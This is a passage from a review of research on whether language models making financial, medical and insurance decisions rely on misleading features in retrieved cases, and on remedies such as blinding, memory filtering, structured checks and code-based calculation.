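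*Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) puts labelled examples of past customers in the prompt and instructs the model to give a new customer the same risk class as an example with similar characteristics. In the sample prompt, an example customer and the new one both want to borrow for a radio or television, but the example customer has repaid existing loans on time and the new one has a "critical account". The instruction doesn't specify which similarities matter. If the model matched on the purpose of the loan, it would be following the prompt, so the prompt's writer would be largely to blame. The model must answer with only "low" or "high", so its answers contain no reasons to categorise.

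*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audits a model's mortgage decisions, using matched pairs built from real American applications to test the effect of proxies for race. It examines whether the decision and the model's stated reasons for a denial change between the two applications in a pair, and it compares the model's reasons with those of real lenders. The same method would suit the warehouse problem, with retrieved cases added and the district changed within each pair.

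*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also checks written explanations of credit risk, using a dataset of 32,581 consumer loans. In one case, the explanation reversed the direction of a factor's effect, as if a report had said that a low floor protects a warehouse from flooding. The language model was explaining a statistical model's prediction, so the error was in its description of that prediction rather than in a decision it made itself.

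Research on grants mostly measures agreement with experts. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' scores. A model could reach that figure by favouring certain fields or by understanding the proposals, and the correlation does not show which. Benchmarks of financial calculation have a similar gap, because they check whether a model calculates correctly, but not whether it would use the result to make a decision. The study of retrieved patients used real past cases and outcomes, but its model answered with a single word.

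The best template for classifying models' reasons comes from software security. *Beyond True or False* (2026) sorts faulty reasoning into 12 types, based on a reading of 400 sampled model-written reports on possible vulnerabilities. Several errors often occurred together. Superficial changes to the code also made the reasoning fail more often, so reasoning that looked correct often depended on surface features of the code. Classifying the text of the reports without testing altered code would have missed this.

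### Whether any study supports a rate

An insurer would want to know how often a model's reasons cite a shared region or category that adds nothing to the risk estimate. As a formula:

rate = decisions whose reasons cite an uninformative match / decisions in which such a match was available

The denominator should include only decisions in which the retrieved cases share a region or category with one option and not the other. Otherwise, if such matches were rare in the archive, a model would seem to rely on them less than it does. The table lists what the main applied studies count and what they lack for calculating this fraction.

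| Study | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nemkova | Escalations predicted, missed and falsely predicted | Past cases and coded reasons |
| *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* | Changes in safety ratings | A choice between options, with past cases |
| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | Types of reasoning error | How often each type occurs |
| Wang and colleagues | Experts' ratings and correlation with transaction data | Facts about individual merchants |
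| Csaszar and colleagues | Pairs of projects in the right order | Variation in region and category, and coded reasons |
| Quan and colleagues | Runs that pick the same county | A check against outcomes, and coded reasons |
| *Hidden in the Reasons* | Shifts in decisions and denial reasons | Retrieved cases |

None of this evidence shows how common the error is. Llama's 210 predictions out of 210 came from a prompt with almost nothing except the country to go on, so they don't establish a general rate of 100%. The example of the multinational shows that the error happens, but one example is compatible with almost any rate above zero.

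A first estimate would not need a very large study. If researchers coded 400 suitable decisions and found the error in 5% of them, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The coders would need the risk factors in every file, and the result would apply only to the model, prompt and archive tested.

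## Trials of remedies

An insurer can try to prevent a model from matching on districts without knowing how often it does so. Researchers have tested remedies at most stages of the process, from storing past cases to calculating a loss. Nobody appears to have tested a remedy on a choice between two options when the retrieved cases share a region with only one of them.

Some remedies change only what the model writes. Plunkett and colleagues' training, for example, made models better at reporting how much weight they give each factor in a decision, but it was not meant to change those weights. If an insurer applied it to a model that judges by district, the model would still pick the worse warehouse but explain the choice more accurately. To show that decisions improved, researchers have to compare them with correct answers or later outcomes, or at least with what the model decides when the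 misleading feature is absent.

### Telling a model to ignore a feature, and hiding it

An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect on its refund decisions by only about a quarter. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that instructions can also backfire. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also removed race and gender from each question to see what the models decided without that information.

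The table gives the average distance, in log-odds, between the informed and the blind answers. A distance of 0 would mean that information about race and gender made no difference to the answers.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
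| Use only the redacted version that follows | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Several also narrowed the average gaps between groups, so a researcher who looked only at those gaps would have judged those instructions partly successful. The distances don't measure how many decisions changed, since the odds can move from a thousand to one to a million to one while the answer stays "yes".

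Christian and Mazor had more success when they showed each model the answer of a copy that had seen only the redacted question. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than when they received no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

The insurer could get the same benefit more simply by deleting the districts from the prompt. A program should probably do the deleting, because when the models wrote redacted questions themselves, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them, depending on the instruction, and Qwen left them in 65% to 78%.

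The trial treats the blind answer as correct. This is reasonable for race in a loan decision, but not when the district is real evidence, as in the example of the uninspected drain.

### Filtering an agent's memory

Before hiding a feature, somebody has to know that it is misleading. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests a filter, called CAMEL, that tries to find such features by itself. It works on the memory of AI agents, which store records of past tasks and retrieve them when a new task looks similar. In one of the benchmark's household tasks, an agent in a simulated kitchen has to cool a tomato and put it on the countertop. Its memory can contain three kinds of spurious correlation:

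- **An observed confounder** is a recorded common cause. Agents that go to the fridge first tend to succeed, but the type of task explains both. The correlation between the two falls from 0.62 to 0.03 once the type of task is taken into account.
- **An unobserved confounder** is a common cause that nobody recorded. Well-tuned agents explore the kitchen in a spiral and also succeed more often. The memory doesn't say how good each agent was, so the spiral looks like the cause of success.
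- **A collider** is a common effect. A run is short if the agent cools the tomato efficiently or if the tomato happens to be on a convenient countertop, and the retriever prefers short runs.

To see how the collider misleads, suppose that efficient cooling and a convenient countertop each occur in half of all runs, independently, and that either one makes a run short. Among the short runs, the agent cooled efficiently in half of those with a convenient countertop and in all of the others. Looking only at short runs therefore makes the countertop seem related to the agent's efficiency, although the two are independent.

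The researchers put records with such patterns into memory and asked questions that invited the agent to rely on them. The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's results on the household tasks, with and without a memory system called A-Mem.

| | Clean tasks solved | Relied on observed confounder | Relied on unobserved confounder | Relied on collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
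| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| A-Mem with CAMEL | 83.9% | 20.5% | 42.5% | 14.8% |

Memory helped the agent with ordinary tasks but also made it much more likely to follow a spurious pattern. The researchers attribute this to the search being equally good at finding useful and misleading records.

CAMEL changes the vectors that the retriever compares. It divides the agent's history into steps, within which the context, such as the room and the current goal, stays the same. When the agent writes a record, CAMEL subtracts what the records of that step have in common:

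stored vector = new vector − average vector of the step

The invented warehouse vectors, with two entries for the district and one for the ground, show the idea. Suppose that the archive receives its files in batches, one for each district, and that one batch contains (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). The average is (3, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The district is gone and only the ground can now affect a match. (In practice, CAMEL uses a running average of the earlier records in the step, so the first record of each step stays as it was.)

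But the subtraction removes anything the records in a batch share, including risk factors. If both warehouses stood on low ground, both vectors would become (0, 0, 0), and the retriever would lose the information about low ground along with the district. The researchers call what remains the "causal" part of a record, but CAMEL has no information about causes and treats all shared content as context.

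CAMEL also deals with colliders by storing a record only if it differs from those already in memory, whether or not the task succeeded. An archive that accepts only flood claims, by contrast, selects its cases by outcome.

At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions in which stored vectors differ more between steps than within them. It treats these directions as context and asks how much a record's score would change if the query moved along them:

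instability = median of |v · stored vector| over all such directions v

CAMEL then moves the most stable records to the top of the list. The search still returns the same records, so a model that reads the whole list will see the misleading ones too.

CAMEL reduced reliance on each kind of pattern by 18 or 19 percentage points, while the best of three rival corrections reduced it by 5 to 11 points. With CAMEL, the agent still followed the unobserved confounder almost six times as often as it did without any memory. The gains were smaller when the memory held few records or when a step mixed several contexts.

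These figures measure what the agent concluded, so they concern decisions and not just explanations. But an insurer might disagree with how the benchmark classifies some conclusions as wrong. In the benchmark's shopping tasks, sellers with large marketing budgets tend to write "premium" in their descriptions and to stock suitable products. The benchmark counts it as an error to expect a purchase to succeed because the description says "premium". The word doesn't make the product suitable, but it is evidence of suitability when the budget is unknown. The same is true of the district with the uninspected drain.

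### Supplying only causal features

In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) tried removing everything except apparent causes from patients' records. They used hospital records from Boston, each with more than 260 features, to predict seven outcomes, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. For each outcome, three causal discovery algorithms, which search for causes in the statistical patterns of a dataset, picked out a subset of the features, and six language models made predictions from that subset alone.

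The smaller feature sets often made the predictions worse. The features from one algorithm lowered performance the most, but those from another helped three open models. The researchers also let the language models edit the algorithms' lists or write their own lists of causes. The table shows AUROC averaged over the seven outcomes on the older of two datasets.

| Features in the prompt | Gemini-2-Pro | Qwen3-8b |
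|---|---|---|
| All | 0.657 | 0.637 |
| Best algorithm's list, edited by the model | 0.640 | 0.645 |
| The model's own list of causes | 0.656 | 0.652 |

The differences are tiny compared with the gap between the language models and ordinary statistical methods. Logistic regression, trained on several thousand patients, averaged about 0.80 using all the features. For readmission, 13 of the 15 language models in the full comparison scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, while logistic regression scored 0.73.

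Garnelo and Czarnecki's tests suggest that a shorter file should be easier for a language model to use. Shortening the files with lists of causes didn't consistently help, so the lists probably left out useful information. Wang and colleagues point out that features that don't cause an outcome can still predict it well. They also blame the algorithms' strict assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, which medical data often violate. Nobody knows the true causes in these records, so "causal" here means only that an algorithm or a language model picked the feature.

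The trial is a better test than most because it compares predictions with real patients' outcomes. It suggests that deleting proxies is a poor general rule for the insurer.

### Explaining the examples

A retrieved case usually has a label but no reasons, so the model has to guess why the case got that label. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, added the reasons. Their models decided whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Word overlap can mislead a model in both tasks, because sentences that share most of their words look as if they agree. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" use the same words but mean different things.

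Each prompt contained eight examples in one of three versions. The first had only labels, and the second added an explanation of the correct label. The third gave an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones, and the model had to write the same kind of explanations for the new item before picking the best-supported label. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations in the examples. The table shows GPT-4o's own accuracy on five of the ten test sets.

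| Test | Labels only | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, same source as the examples | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Inference, misleading word overlap | 88% | 86% | 89% |
| Inference, written to fool models | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Paraphrase, same source as the examples | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Paraphrase, misleading word overlap | 65% | 64% | 71% |

For each of five models, explaining every label beat both alternatives on at least six of the eight unfamiliar test sets. On familiar data it often did worse, and Phi-4, a small open model, lost about ten points on the ordinary paraphrase test. Honda and Oka suggest that copying the pattern of the examples works well when the new items come from the same source, and that the added explanations interfere.

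Explaining only the correct label seems to add little. On three difficult test sets, GPT-4o averaged 68.2% with such explanations and 68.8% with plain examples and an instruction to think step by step. It averaged 70.9% with explanations of every label. Searching for similar and varied examples, without explanations, did about as well on the misleading paraphrases (72%) but worse on the inferences written to fool models (59%).

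For each past case, the insurer's prompt would give reasons why the warehouse might have flooded and reasons why it might have stayed dry. The prompt would then at least include the height of the warehouse's floor. Honda and Oka scored the answers against known labels, so their results show gains in accuracy but not whether the explanations describe how the model reached its answers. Those gains may not carry over to flood risk, which has to be estimated, because they came from language problems with right answers.

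### Checking each cause against the file

A prompt can also make the model check whether the causes of past losses are present in the new case. McConomy, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?* on ten invented case studies of AI systems in real estate. The models received a library of 87 risk patterns, based on research and incident records, instead of individual past cases. Each pattern lists the conditions that make a harm possible, the chain of events that leads to it, the harm and the evidence. A pattern for floods might list a low floor and a blocked drain as its conditions.

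The models named the ten patterns that best fitted each case. With the structured prompt, they first made a shortlist of 15. They then marked every condition as present, partly present or absent, with a quotation from the case, traced the chain of events in the new setting, and listed whatever would make the harm more or less likely. The table shows the share of an expert's five chosen patterns that appeared among the model's ten. Picking ten patterns at random would find about 11% of the expert's choices.

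| Prompt | GPT-4o | Grok | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 50% | 53% | 55% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 44% | 57% | 47% |
| Structured check | 45% | 83% | No usable answers |
| Debate between four roles | 47% | 51% | 48% |

Grok improved by 30 percentage points with the structured prompt, and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting gave it almost none of that gain. GPT-4o did no better with the structure than without it, and DeepSeek R1 reached its output limit in all 30 runs before producing a list. The structured prompt had two stages and the chain-of-thought prompt had one, so part of Grok's gain may come from the extra stage. However, the debate had four stages and didn't help.

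The expert was the lead author, who chose the five patterns before seeing any output but had also worked on the method. McConomy and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the expert's preferences should affect all the prompts equally. That argument holds only if the structured method doesn't resemble the expert's own way of working. The trial also measures only agreement with one person about which risks to consider, and doesn't include choices between options or later outcomes.

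McConomy and colleagues also value the written record that the structure produces, because a reader can check each quotation against the file. An insurer, for example, would quickly catch a false claim about a drain. The trial measured an improvement in Grok's rankings, but it shows only that the written reasons look better. The researchers didn't test whether the marked conditions determined the ranking, for instance by deleting a quoted fact and running the model again.

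### Requiring a calculation

The insurer can require a calculation when the right choice depends on one. In the comparisons of rivers and mountains, reasoning before answering made models' choices more consistent with their own numbers, but not fully consistent. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models carry a financial calculation through to a decision.

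In one illustration, a bank has $50 million in assets it can sell quickly and expects $45 million in withdrawals during a crisis. Its coverage is 50 / 45, or 111%. If a downgrade disqualifies $8 million of the assets, coverage drops to 42 / 45, or 93%. A model could divide correctly and still get the wrong answer by failing to subtract the $8 million.

The benchmark has 205 invented tasks. Thirty of them are chains in which each result affects the next stage. For example, a fall in prices triggers a demand for collateral, which forces a bank to borrow. Models had one attempt at each task, without tools, and passed only if every required part of the answer was right. The table gives results for six of the eleven models.

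| Model | All tasks passed | Chained tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 44.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The best models are therefore fairly reliable, and long chains didn't lower their accuracy much. They may be slightly better than these figures suggest, because some answers marked wrong had the right conclusion but a missing field or a wrong sign, and Yousefi and colleagues doubt a few of their own reference answers.

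The most relevant failures came after a correct calculation, so checking only the arithmetic would not have caught them. Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated that a borrower had a 13.39% chance of default, rising to 23.62% under stress. The task set a limit of 15% for the stressed figure, but the model compared it with the unstressed figure and reported no breach. GPT-6 Sol and its smaller sibling Luna calculated that a bank's core capital was falling and then accepted a claim that the bank was strengthening its capital.

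An insurer's model could likewise calculate both expected losses correctly and then reject A because of the floods in its district. *RiskReason* can't show how often that would happen. Its prompts contain no past cases that could lead the model to decide against its own calculations, and the researchers reviewed the failures too unevenly to give a rate for each kind.

The opposite error also occurred in one task, where Luna understated the bank's exposure but still correctly decided to escalate the matter. Scoring only the decisions would not have revealed the understatement.

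### Calculating in text and in code

A model can write a program and let a computer do the arithmetic. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares this method with written reasoning on problems of increasing length. Accuracy with written reasoning fell from 69% on problems with two operations to 11% on problems with six. With programs in Python or Lean, it never fell below 86%.

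The advantage of code can be much smaller on realistic questions. On the hard financial problems in *FinMMR* (2025), which combine text with images, models averaged 37.6% accuracy with code and 36.2% with written reasoning, excluding one model. Code can also fail to run. Only 10.9% of one model's programs ran, and its accuracy was 6.2% with code, compared with 40.3% with written reasoning.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the likely reason. A program makes the arithmetic exact, but the model still has to turn the question into the right program. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through each problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the reasoning into code. This corrected 91.7% of the numerical errors and brought accuracy to 87.8%, so most of the remaining mistakes presumably came from the reasoning.

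A model given a ready-made calculator does not have to write the formula itself. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports a trial by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators for specific medical tasks cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT. The calculators also worked better than letting the model write its own code. Such calculators can also be built automatically, with some loss of reliability. *AgentMD* describes a system that turned published medical risk scores into more than 2,000 calculators. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of the researchers' tests.

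All these trials scored the calculated answer, and none included a choice based on it. Expected loss takes only one multiplication per warehouse, which current models rarely get wrong, so code would do little to improve the insurer's arithmetic. It would help more if the program also compared the two losses and picked the smaller one, because nothing the model had read about the district could then affect the step from the numbers to the choice.

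The district could still affect the numbers the program uses. If the surveyor wrote only that the ground is "fairly high", the model must turn those words into a probability, and three flooded cases from the same district may push its estimate up. The program would then do the arithmetic correctly but get the wrong loss. Comparing estimates made with and without the past cases, as in the proposed warehouse experiment, would show the shift, but someone would still have to judge whether the cases contained real evidence.
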